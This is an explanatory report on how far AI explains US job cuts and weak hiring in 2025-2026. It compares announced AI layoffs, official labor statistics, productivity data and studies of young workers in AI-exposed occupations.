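Critics often accuse companies of AI washing, which means blaming AI for cuts made for other reasons. Companies have a motive to do this, because naming AI in a layoff announcement "can win over investors", according to Andy Challenger. A company that blames falling sales or careless hiring admits to a problem, whereas one that blames AI can present the same cut as part of a plan. But Challenger also said that naming AI can drive away current and prospective employees, so the strength of the motive varies. It should be strongest at listed companies whose investors are enthusiastic about AI.

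The job cuts at Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, show how hard it is to tell whether AI is the real reason for a layoff. In a letter to shareholders in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said the company would go from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000 because a much smaller team could do more with AI tools. The share price jumped after the announcement. Dorsey said the business was strong, which counts against the idea that Block was using AI to disguise financial trouble.

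But Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019, before the pandemic. Even after the cut it was about one and a half times that size, so it might have made much the same reduction simply because it had hired too many people. Both explanations could be true, since AI tools may have persuaded Dorsey that the company could manage without people it had never really needed. The count can't show this because it records only one reason for each cut.

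Atlassian, the project-management software company, cut about a tenth of its staff in March 2026. It said the savings would help pay for investment in AI and in sales to large customers. In a case like this, people lose their jobs to help fund AI, even though AI has not taken over their work. According to CME Group, Andy Challenger made the same point about April's cuts, saying that the money for those roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs.

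It would be misleading to call that AI washing, because the company's spending on AI really is a cause of the cuts. 

A job cut made to fund AI investment has different implications for employment than one made because software has taken over the tasks. If AI investment slowed, a company like Atlassian could afford to hire again, but workers whose tasks had been automated would have no jobs to return to.

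Companies also cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. In the *Harvard Business Review* article *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential, Not Its Performance* (2026), Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan reported that far more executives had reduced staff in anticipation of AI than because of systems already in use. Those jobs are gone, and the employer may have been sincere in attributing the cuts to AI. If the software works less well than expected and the company has to rehire, the cuts will stay in the AI total because Challenger, Gray & Christmas doesn't revise past data.

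The magazine Human Resources Director suggested checking whether a company's plan names the work that AI will change. If it doesn't, the plan looks much like ordinary cost-cutting. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market analytics firm Lightcast, told the magazine that she was not seeing AI replace workers on a large scale in the labor data.

Another way to look for AI washing is to check which reasons employers cited less often as they cited AI more. If companies were relabeling ordinary cuts as AI cuts on a large scale, vague reasons such as restructuring should have declined more than closings, since it is hard to blame AI for shutting a store or factory.

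| Stated reason | Monthly average, January–September 2025 | Monthly average, January–August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,931 | 14,522 | +652% |
| Technological updates | 2,247 | 171 | −92% |
| Market and economic conditions | 23,136 | 13,167 | −43% |
| Closings | 16,072 | 11,422 | −29% |
| Restructuring | 11,161 | 9,206 | −18% |

Job cuts attributed to restructuring fell by less than those attributed to closings, which suggests that companies did not relabel restructuring cuts as AI cuts on a large scale. Cuts attributed to market and economic conditions fell by more than those attributed to closings, so some companies may have switched from blaming the economy to blaming AI. But 2025 was a year of tariff uncertainty, and companies might have blamed the economy less often afterward anyway. The comparison is too crude to rule out AI washing, and it can't detect a company that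 would have cut no jobs without AI as an excuse.

### The case that the label understates AI's role

Many announcements are too vague to classify. In November 2025 Fortune (2025) noted that some companies cited corporate restructuring in general terms, while others said they were redirecting money to AI. A company that cites only "restructuring" hasn't explained why it is restructuring. Restructuring was the leading reason given for job cuts in August 2026, rising to 16,173 cuts from 2,815 in July, while AI-attributed cuts fell by two-thirds. Some of the companies that cited restructuring may have been reorganizing around AI without mentioning it.

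Through August, Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 116,175 job cuts that employers attributed to AI, 73,649 to restructuring and 35,873 to cost-cutting. If every cut in the last two categories were also due to AI, AI's share of the total would rise from 22% to 43%. The real share is surely well below 43%, because companies restructured and cut costs long before they had AI.

AI could also have caused some of the cuts that employers attributed to other reasons. From January to July, employers attributed 40,758 cuts to lost contracts. If a bank replaced an outside call center with a chatbot, the call center's owner could truthfully attribute the resulting cuts to a lost contract, and they would not be counted as AI cuts even though AI had caused them.

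Employers also have reasons not to attribute job cuts to AI. Montefiore's contract with its nurses places an obligation on it if it replaces workers with AI, and other unions may ask for similar terms. Andy Challenger expected companies to become more careful about their announcements as regulation developed, which he said would make AI's effect on jobs "more opaque". A future fall in AI-attributed cuts might therefore mean only that lawyers had advised employers not to cite AI.

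The count also misses many small cuts, whatever their cause. In late 2025, the jobs website Glassdoor warned of a steady trickle of them, which it called "forever layoffs", as Fortune (2025) reported. Jobs that companies leave unfilled because of AI are missing too, and they could be the largest gap.

### Goldman Sachs's tally

In its own count, the investment bank Goldman Sachs found 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The Challenger total since 2023 was 214,218 by the end of November, CFi.CN reported, or 193,226 without November's cuts. Goldman's figure is about 8% higher than the total without November, which covers nearly the same period.

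The two totals are close, which suggests that neither omits many public announcements. But both rely on what companies said, so if companies exaggerated or concealed AI's role, both totals would be wrong in the same direction.

Goldman's total averages about 5,000 layoffs a month over three and a half years, compared with 1.7 million layoffs and discharges in July 2026. The average doesn't show how recent most of the cuts are. Two-thirds of the Challenger total through November came in 2026.

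Goldman also saw AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. But it estimated that construction employment tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above its trend.

The 208,000 and 319,000 figures measure different things, so the difference of 111,000 is not the net number of jobs AI has created. The 208,000 is a running total of layoffs. Many of those people will have found other work, and the total leaves out posts that companies never filled. The 319,000 is the gap between employment and a trend that Goldman estimated, so a different estimate of the trend would change it. Even if the totals balanced, a dismissed graphic designer in New York would be unlikely to take a construction job at a data center in Texas, and much of that construction work will end when the buildings are finished.

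### Asking employers to disclose AI's role

Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers filing WARN notices whether technological innovation or automation contributed to the layoffs. Employers who say yes must name the technology, such as AI or robots. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices by then, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had said yes.

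Nationwide, employers had attributed more than 50,000 cuts to AI over much the same period. The contrast with New York could mean that companies exaggerate AI's role when they talk to investors and are more careful on an official form. It could also mean that AI did contribute, but companies saw no benefit in telling the state. New York's results don't show which explanation is right, because they cover one state and only the larger layoffs, but they do show that adding a question to a form is not enough to get useful answers.

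Members of Congress have relied on the Challenger count for lack of better data. The Office of Rep. Foushee (2025), for example, cited the October 2025 figures in a report on AI and jobs. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs, hiring and retraining to the Labor Department every quarter, along with posts left unfilled because of AI. In August 2026, Andy Challenger was still describing regulation as starting to take shape.

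The question about unfilled posts is the most valuable part of the proposal, because counts of announcements cannot include them. But employers would still decide for themselves whether AI was the cause, and they could be as reluctant to say so as they were in New York. Their answers would be easier to check if they also had to report which software they had introduced and which tasks it now performed, facts that Montefiore had not made clear.

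## Official figures on layoffs, hiring and unemployment

Government data and the Challenger report both show that employers dismissed few people in 2026, but only the Challenger report shows a plunge in July. Employers announced 46% fewer job cuts that month than in July 2025, while the government's count of layoffs and discharges fell by only about 4%, from 1,772,000 to 1,702,000. Hiring was also weak, so the low number of dismissals did not mean strong job growth.

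| Source | What it covers | When figures appear | A recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| JOLTS | About 21,000 workplaces | A month after the month ends | 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in October 2026 |
| Initial jobless claims | New applications for unemployment benefits | Five days after the week ends | 181,000 in a week in late November 2026 |
| WARN notices | Large layoffs and plant closings | Usually before the layoff | Nearly 40,000 people in 21 states in one month of autumn 2025 |
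| Payroll survey | About 650,000 worksites | About a week after the month ends | 6,000 fewer jobs in November 2026 |
| Household survey | About 60,000 households | With the payroll survey | 4.0% unemployment in November 2026 |

### Announced cuts beside actual layoffs

July's layoff figure of 1,702,000 comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted* (2026). Setting the month's announced cuts against it gives

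33,429 ÷ 1,702,000 ≈ 0.02

or one announced cut for every 51 layoffs and discharges. Challenger, Gray & Christmas does not adjust its count for the season, so the unadjusted JOLTS figure of 1,652,000 is a slightly better match. It gives one in 49.

Many of the job cuts announced in July will happen later or not at all, so the ratio does not show what share of July's layoffs employers had announced. Timing matters less over a longer period. From May 2025 to October 2026, excluding March 2026, announced cuts came to about 4% of layoffs and discharges, so July's 2% was about half the usual ratio.

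Announcements cover so few layoffs partly because many happen at small workplaces. In July, private workplaces with fewer than 50 employees accounted for 42% of private layoffs and discharges, and those with 1,000 or more for 7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. JOLTS counts each shop or branch separately, so some of these small workplaces belong to large companies.

Layoffs are also concentrated in industries with a lot of short-term work. Professional and business services (which include temporary staffing agencies), leisure and hospitality, and construction together accounted for about half of July's total. Finance and insurance had 15,000 layoffs before seasonal adjustment, and the information industry, which includes publishing, telecommunications and some software companies, had 36,000. If AI had doubled layoffs in these two industries, the national total would have risen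 by only about 3%.

JOLTS could not reliably detect a change of that size. In a test of the change from April to May 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2026) put the smallest statistically significant change in total layoffs at 237,000, about seven times the total cuts employers announced in July. The Bureau's revisions can also exceed that announced total. It raised its first estimate for July, 1,666,000, by 36,000 and its August figure by 127,000.

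The two series have not moved closely together recently, as these selected months show. The older layoff figures are from YCharts' *US Layoffs and Discharges* (2026), which republishes the Bureau's data.

| Month | Announced cuts | Layoffs and discharges | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 47,999 | 1,843,000 | 2.6% |
| October 2025 | 153,074 | 1,891,000 | 8.1% |
| January 2026 | 108,435 | 1,660,000 | 6.5% |
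| May 2026 | 97,006 | 1,761,000 | 5.5% |
| June 2026 | 45,849 | 1,785,000 | 2.6% |
| July 2026 | 33,429 | 1,702,000 | 2.0% |
| August 2026 | 52,881 | 1,768,000 | 3.0% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,567,000 | 2.8% |

Over the 17 months from May 2025 to October 2026 (again without March), the correlation between the two series is 0.33, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. Without October 2025, when both were unusually high, the correlation is almost exactly zero. The two series moved in the same direction in 8 of 15 month-to-month changes, about as often as would be expected by chance.

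After employers announced 153,074 cuts in October 2025, layoffs fell to about 1.66 million and stayed there for three months, so a lag between announcements and layoffs does not seem to explain the weak correlation within the same month. A better defense of the Challenger count is that JOLTS is noisy too, and noise in either series weakens the correlation. The comparison is also a limited test because it covers only 17 months, none of them in a recession. Both series rose sharply in the 2020 recession.

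The federal workforce reductions of 2025 show another reason why the series diverge. Government employers announced 279,445 cuts in the first quarter of that year, but the jobs disappeared more than six months later, mostly through departures that JOLTS does not count as layoffs. In September 2025, 137,000 people left federal jobs, about four times as many as in July, but only 9,000 of them were laid off or discharged. Many of the others had agreed months earlier to resign under deferred buyouts. Trading Economics' *US Economy Adds 64K Jobs in November* reported that federal employment then fell by 162,000 in October.

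### Jobless claims and WARN notices

Initial jobless claims are the quickest official sign of layoffs. The Labor Department publishes each week's total on the following Thursday, and the figures have no sampling error because state agencies count the applications they receive. Late November's 181,000 claims were the lowest weekly total since 1969. The workforce has more than doubled since then, so workers were much less likely to file a claim than in 1969.

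Unemployment claims leave out many dismissals. At 181,000 a week, they total about 780,000 a month, half the number of layoffs and discharges in October. People fired for misconduct often don't qualify for benefits, and some who do qualify find work before they apply. Weekly figures are also hard to adjust for holidays, and the late November total covers the week of Thanksgiving. A four-week average, like the one CBS News cited in August when claims were falling, is more reliable.

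WARN notices should give earlier warning than unemployment claims, since federal law generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland combines state records of these notices. According to CBS News' *What the jobs report says about the economy*, the bank's data show that nearly 40,000 people in 21 states received notice in one month of autumn 2025, evidently October.

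Employers announced almost four times as many cuts that October. Both numbers could be right, because the bank's figure leaves out more than half the states, and a company that spreads its cuts over many sites or relies on buyouts may not have to file a WARN notice. These notices are good evidence that particular people are about to lose their jobs, but they can't provide a national total.

Claims are therefore the strongest official evidence that layoffs were low in 2026, and JOLTS supports them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 324,000 fewer layoffs and discharges in October 2026 than a year earlier, a fall of 17%. Layoffs were higher in October 2025 than in any other month of the second half of that year, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. But layoffs in October 2026 were also lower than in any of the other months compared above.

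### A market with little hiring and little firing

The monthly rates below are percentages of total employment.

| | July 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires | 3.3% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Quits | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Layoffs and discharges | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

These rates barely moved in 15 months. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) described October's layoff rate as near historic lows. Hiring was also low compared with the years just after the pandemic, when employers were competing for workers. Unfilled openings fell from 7.5% of all jobs, filled and unfilled, in March 2022 to 4.0% in December 2025.

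A low-hire, low-fire market suits people who have a job they like, but it makes it hard for others to find work or change jobs. An economist told CBS News in August that recently laid-off workers were finding jobs as fast as the economy was creating them. That leaves few new jobs for graduates and others looking for their first job.

By October 2026 quits had risen by 320,000 from a year earlier and layoffs had fallen. Samuel Tombs, the chief US economist at Pantheon Macroeconomics, had expected layoffs to rise. He argued in December 2025 that because fewer people were quitting, businesses wanting to control labor costs could no longer rely on attrition and would have to turn to layoffs, as Briefly's *Job openings barely improved in October, hitting 7.7 million* reported.

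Employment in finance and insurance fell even though layoffs barely changed. In September 2026, these companies hired 104,000 people, down from 152,000 a year earlier, and laid off 39,000, compared with 37,000. Departures exceeded hires in July, August and September, by about 35,000 in total.

One would expect this pattern if AI were letting banks and insurers leave posts empty, but also if high interest rates had reduced demand for loans. The JOLTS data can't show which explanation is right, and the estimates for a single industry are less reliable than the national ones.

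In October, job openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Irwin pointed out that these white-collar fields had seen weak job growth and seemed among the most vulnerable to AI. The rise in openings complicates the AI explanation, because companies that had permanently replaced workers with software would have little reason to advertise so many jobs. But hiring in both industries changed little that month.

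### Why employers held on to their staff

One explanation for low layoffs is that employers remember the labor shortages of 2021 and 2022. A company that struggled to find workers then may keep people it doesn't quite need, because replacing them later could be slow and expensive. Economists call this labor hoarding. The high share of unfilled jobs in 2022 shows that the shortages were real, but not that they still influence managers. Low layoffs are themselves weak evidence for the theory, since it is meant to explain them.

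Hoarding also explains low layoffs better than it explains weak hiring. It gives employers a reason not to dismiss people, and perhaps a reason not to hire when they already have spare staff. But if it were the main cause of weak hiring, openings should have stayed low too, and they rose by 569,000 in the year to October.

Slower growth of the labor force (everyone working or looking for work) could explain why openings rose without much more hiring. The labor force shrank by 1 million over the year to November, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, told clients that the economy was at or very near full employment and could not create many jobs because most people who wanted work already had it.

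Hourly wages rose by only 3.0% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so the average worker's pay bought less than before. This is evidence against Weinberg's view, because employers should have been bidding up pay if workers were that scarce. Pay may not yet have caught up with a recent shortage, but falling real wages fit better with a market in which workers have little bargaining power. Quits were higher than in 2025, though not high enough to suggest otherwise.

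Another explanation is uncertainty. A manager who doesn't know what fuel, loans or imported parts will cost next year may put off both hiring and firing, because both are expensive to reverse. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union described this kind of caution in September. July's figures fit this explanation, since hires fell by 278,000 from June and layoffs did not rise. The increase in openings by October fits it less well. The Bureau counts a job as open only if the employer is actively recruiting and the work could start within 30 days, and a company that was putting off hiring would not be recruiting for such a job.

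Companies have less need to lay off workers when profits and investment are strong. The evidence is clearest in durable goods manufacturing, which includes machinery and electronics, where job openings rose from 255,000 in July 2025 to 429,000 in July 2026. Rainey attributed part of manufacturing's November job growth to heavy investment in AI, which has also created construction work at data centers. However, CBS News reported in autumn 2025 that companies outside technology had begun cutting workers even as their profits grew.

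The explanations are compatible, and different ones may apply to different industries. For example, a bank facing high interest rates and a factory making data center equipment can both report few layoffs. The shrinking labor force probably matters most for the national unemployment rate, and uncertainty for the weak summer hiring. None of the figures can show how many more people employers would have hired without AI.

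### What the war, inflation and tariffs did

The Iran war raised oil prices, and tariffs raised the cost of imported goods and parts. Companies facing higher costs can raise prices, accept lower profits, hire fewer people or lay off workers. In 2026 they seem to have adjusted mainly through prices, real wages and hiring, and much less through layoffs.

Inflation may have helped to prevent layoffs. When wages rise by 3.0% and prices by 3.7%, an employer whose own prices keep pace with inflation pays about 0.7% less in real terms for an hour of work, without dismissing anyone or cutting anyone's pay in dollars. But a trucking company whose fuel bill rises much faster than its prices may still have to cut jobs.

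Layoffs did not rise even in the industries that should have been most vulnerable. In transportation, warehousing and utilities, they fell from 121,000 in July 2025 to 112,000 in July 2026. They fell by another 36,000 between September and October. JOLTS and the Challenger report group industries differently, but if the fourfold rise in announced transportation cuts had reflected a wave of dismissals, JOLTS should have shown some increase.

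Retailers and manufacturers, which buy many of the goods subject to tariffs, also laid off fewer people in July than a year earlier. Retail layoffs fell from 173,000 to 146,000, and manufacturing layoffs from 113,000 to 93,000. These declines don't prove that tariffs were harmless, because tariff uncertainty had already affected the July 2025 figures. Tariffs may have kept layoffs from falling further, or reduced hiring instead.

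The shocks are easier to connect with slow job growth. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggested that employers were starting to hold back on hiring because of high interest rates and inflation. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs that month, the most of any industry the article listed. People whose pay is falling behind prices may well eat out and travel less, but the figure covers only one month and the article did not give a cause for the loss.

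Employers could absorb these shocks without mass layoffs because they normally hire so many people that even a small cut in hiring can cancel out job growth. Companies that had been hiring slowly since 2025 also had fewer surplus workers to dismiss when costs rose. Hiring cuts might not be enough if demand fell further, because employers that have already stopped hiring must either wait for workers to leave or dismiss them.

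### How payrolls and unemployment both fell in November

Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0%. Payrolls and unemployment can fall at the same time because they come from different surveys and measure different things.

The payroll survey asks employers how many jobs they have, and the household survey asks people whether they are working or looking for work. According to CME Group, the payroll survey covers about 650,000 worksites and the household survey covers 60,000 households. A person with two jobs appears twice in the payroll figures and once in the household figures. Self-employed people appear only in the household survey. The payroll survey is much larger and better for tracking the number of jobs, but it cannot measure unemployment.

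The unemployment rate is

**unemployed people ÷ (employed people + unemployed people)**

and a person without a job counts as unemployed only while looking for one. About 6.9 million people were unemployed in November, which at a rate of 4.0% implies a labor force of about 172.5 million. The labor force had shrunk by 178,000 since October. If all 178,000 had been unemployed people who stopped looking, their departure alone would have lowered the rate by a tenth of a percentage point, which was the actual fall. Not one of them would have needed to find a job.

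In reality, some of those who left the labor force will have retired from jobs, and other people will have entered it. But the calculation shows why Long told Inquisitr (*US economy loses 6,000 jobs in November as unemployment falls to 4%*, 2026) that the report was shocking, even though unemployment fell. Weinberg, who called the same report "awesomely strong", took the shrinking labor force as a sign that employers had run out of people to hire, while Long saw people giving up their search for work.

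Their disagreement matters for judging AI's effect because if AI had made office jobs so hard to find that some people stopped looking, those people would not appear in the unemployment rate or in any count of layoffs. People also leave the labor force to retire, study or look after relatives, and a fall in immigration reduces it too. The November totals do not separate these causes, so the 4.0% unemployment rate is weaker evidence of a healthy job market than it seems.

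When the labor force shrinks by 1 million over a year, employment can fall by about 80,000 a month without raising an unemployment rate of 4%. The unemployment rate was first estimated at 4.6% for November 2025, and part of its decline since then came from the shrinking labor force.

November's payroll loss was too small to mean much by itself. Government employment fell by 12,000, and private employers added 6,000 jobs. The Bureau will revise the figure as more employers reply, and revisions can be large. In early November, the Bureau put September's gain at 60,000, but a month later it reduced that to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). That revision was almost ten times the size of November's loss. The Bureau also lowered its estimate of October's gain from 165,000 to 144,000.

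The slowdown is clearer over several months. J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026) reported that, after those revisions, payrolls had grown by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. From September to November they grew by an average of 47,000 a month, with almost all of the growth in October and little change in the other two months.

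Headlines about "stalled hiring" described this lack of net growth. Employers still made 5.4 million hires in October, and the JOLTS figures for November were not due until 5 January 2027. The low level of jobless claims suggests that a wave of layoffs did not cause the stall, so fewer hires or more voluntary departures are more likely causes.

The Bureau adjusts its JOLTS estimates of hires and separations so that the difference between them stays close to the payroll survey's change in employment. If the payroll survey was wrong about November, the JOLTS figures will probably share the error when they come out. They can still help to show whether hires or separations changed.

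### Output per hour

If employers were replacing workers with AI on a large scale, labor productivity, or output per hour, should rise unusually fast, because they would be producing at least as much with fewer hours of work. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

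So there is no sign of the acceleration that very rapid replacement would cause. Productivity growth of 2.1% is still respectable, and AI may have contributed. But companies also become more productive by buying better machines or organizing work better, and the overall figure does not separate these causes.

Productivity figures can rule out only a large effect. Suppose AI took over the work of 0.5% of employees in a year, which is almost 800,000 of about 159 million payroll jobs. If output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by about half a percentage point more than it otherwise would, and ordinary fluctuations can easily hide an increase of that size. Employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI from January to November. Even if all those jobs had already gone and software had taken over all the work, the cuts would have added less than a tenth of a point to productivity growth.

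The effect on productivity also depends on what displaced workers do next. If AI replaces a programmer who then takes a lower-paid restaurant job, output per hour may rise at the software company, but the economy gains a job in an industry where output per hour is low. The national average could then change little even though AI had displaced a worker.

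## Studies that compare jobs more and less exposed to AI

National totals can't isolate AI's effect on jobs, because interest rates, prices and trade policy changed over the same years. Economists have therefore compared occupations with high and low AI exposure. Most of the recent US studies of young workers find that employers are hiring fewer of them into exposed jobs, and very few studies find extra layoffs. Researchers still disagree about how much of the drop in hiring AI caused, since exposed jobs also differ from other jobs in pay, education and how easily people can do them from home.

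### How researchers score exposure

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Eloundou and colleagues had people and the model GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. In a widely used version of the score, a task counts fully if the model could do this alone, and by half if it would need extra software. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks. The model alone could speed up 8 of them, and with extra software it could speed up another 6. The score is

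(8 + 0.5 × 6) ÷ 20 = 0.55

Researchers then rank occupations by score and usually divide them into fifths.

A newer approach is to measure what people use AI for. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with the company's Claude models by task, and separates uses in which AI does the work from uses in which it helps a person do it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used scores from both the older and newer approaches and got similar results.

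GPT-4's ratings date from 2023, and today's AI agents can do much more, so some occupations that ranked low then may be exposed now. Usage data are more current, but they cover only one company's customers. A high score also describes tasks rather than whole jobs, and AI may take over many of a job's tasks without eliminating the job, as Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) argued.

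### A worked comparison

Suppose that in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, 1,000 people aged 22 to 25 worked in the more exposed occupations and another 1,000 in the less exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the percentage changes below in payroll records.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 1,000 | 890 | −11% |
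| Less exposed occupations | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |

A *difference-in-differences* comparison subtracts one change from the other:

(−11) − (+10) = −21 percentage points

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a national recession. The same figures can also show how far the exposed group is below where it would be if it had kept pace:

1 − (890 ÷ 1,100) = 19%

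The study's headline figure of 19% is the shortfall in employment among young workers in exposed jobs, compared with other young workers. Employment in the exposed group fell by 11%, and the rest of the shortfall comes from employment growth among the others.

Researchers can also make the same comparison for older workers. If employment of 40-year-olds grew by 10% in both groups of occupations, their gap is zero, and the whole 21-point gap is specific to young workers. This method, called a triple difference, removes the effect of anything that affected exposed occupations equally at every age.

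### What else could open such a gap

The comparison measures AI's effect only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, which is doubtful for several reasons. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. If higher rates alone had lowered employment in exposed jobs by 8 points relative to other jobs, AI would account for at most 13 of the 21 points.

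Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Programmers are among the workers most exposed to AI, so a return to normal staffing would look like an AI effect. Offshoring is harder to rule out, because language models can often help with work done on a screen, and companies can also send that work to another country. If a US company employs fewer junior accountants, its payroll looks the same whether the cause is AI or offshoring.

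Workers can also move between the groups. Suppose AI kept 100 young people out of exposed jobs, and 50 of them took less exposed jobs. The exposed group would be 100 smaller and the other group 50 larger, so the gap would widen by 150 even though only 50 fewer people were in work. If AI instead reduced hiring equally in both groups, the comparison would show no effect. For these reasons, a gap of 19% can't be converted directly into a number of jobs lost nationwide.

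### Why employers would stop hiring first

Attrition requires no severance pay, whereas a company that dismisses trained staff may have to pay to replace them if the software disappoints.

The same expectation can stop hiring without causing a layoff. Suppose recruiting and training a junior analyst costs a company $15,000, dismissing one costs $10,000, and each analyst earns the company $12,000 a year more than they are paid. If the job is certain to last three years, the company gains $36,000 for its $15,000 and should hire. Now suppose its managers see a 70% chance that software will be able to do the job after one year.

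- Expected gain from hiring: $12,000 + 0.3 × $24,000 = $19,200
- Expected cost: $15,000 + 0.7 × $10,000 = $22,000

The company has stopped hiring, although the software has not done any of the work yet. The company is keeping its current analysts because it has already paid to train them and each will still earn it $12,000 this year.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, built a formal model of this kind. They concluded from it that the fall in junior hiring may be temporary if companies overestimate what AI will soon be able to do.

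Hosseini and Lichtinger also explain why junior workers would be affected most. AI can take over the simpler tasks that companies give to beginners, such as debugging code or reviewing legal documents. It can also make beginners faster at their remaining tasks, so that a company needs fewer beginners. But it could help beginners do some of their seniors' work, which would raise demand for them. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that companies adopting AI had dropped exposed tasks from their advertisements for junior posts after 2023, but found no measurable shift of senior tasks into those posts.

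Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a related reason, which is that language models are better at replacing written-down knowledge than knowledge gained through practice. New graduates have mostly written-down knowledge to offer, while experienced workers have both. When the researchers scored occupations for both kinds of knowledge, they found that young workers' employment grew more slowly where written-down knowledge mattered most. But that pattern was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation.

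Human resources executives also say they see AI's effects more in avoided hiring and merged roles than in layoffs, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

However, hiring can fall for reasons other than AI, and whatever the reason, people who don't yet have a job are hurt most. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis have argued that the low-hire, low-fire market could explain much of young workers' trouble. Graduates may be especially vulnerable because they enter the workforce at 22 or later, so they depend more on new hiring in their early twenties. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that they found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

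### Young workers in payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* is the best-known study reporting evidence that AI affects employment. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company. The main sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement of workers. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The employment shortfall in more exposed jobs appears among workers aged 22 to 25, with nothing comparable among experienced workers. Measured as in the worked example, it grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

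The gap comes from hiring. Young workers in both groups left or lost their jobs less often than before, and this separation rate fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed.

The losses were also concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do the work for them. Young workers' employment did not show the same decline in occupations where people mostly use it as an assistant. This is some of the study's best evidence that AI is involved, since there is no obvious reason why interest rates would affect the two groups of occupations differently.

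Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested rival explanations by adjusting for other features of each occupation. The figures below compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using a sample that goes back to 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap for workers aged 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
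| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI, partly because the industries that rates affect most, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. The adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mainly in industries that produce goods, so it could miss an effect on office work. But the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is hard to explain if rates were the main cause.

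The end of the technology boom doesn't explain the gap well either. The estimate barely changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, and it was only slightly smaller when they left out technology firms. The evidence on offshoring is less direct. They found that exposure also predicted slower growth in jobs that people can't do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist. Employers can't easily send that work abroad, so offshoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

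Education is the most serious problem for these comparisons. Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the gap, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have been hurting graduates, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic. Or AI may be replacing what people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. The data can't show which explanation is right, because there are hardly any low-exposure graduate jobs to compare with. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has a workforce that is more than 35% graduates.

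Timing is another objection. Google's chief economist and a colleague raised it in a 2026 critique, Iscenko and Curto Millet's *Looking for the Ladder*. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, the critique found that job postings had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT. Google sells AI and has an interest in the answer, but the dates make it hard to blame ChatGPT for the whole decline.

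Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends differed earlier. Exposed jobs for young workers boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on other jobs by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, by about November 2022, and the other 17 took exposed jobs well below their 2018 and 2019 level. A return to normal should have stopped at that level, so the reply is convincing against the idea that the pandemic boom explains the whole fall, but it doesn't show that AI explains the other 17 points.

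The ADP sample may also be unusual. It contains few small firms and has more exposed jobs than the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey (ACS), a large household survey by the Census Bureau, for 2022 to 2024:

| Gap for young workers, most exposed fifth against least exposed | ADP | ACS |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
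| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
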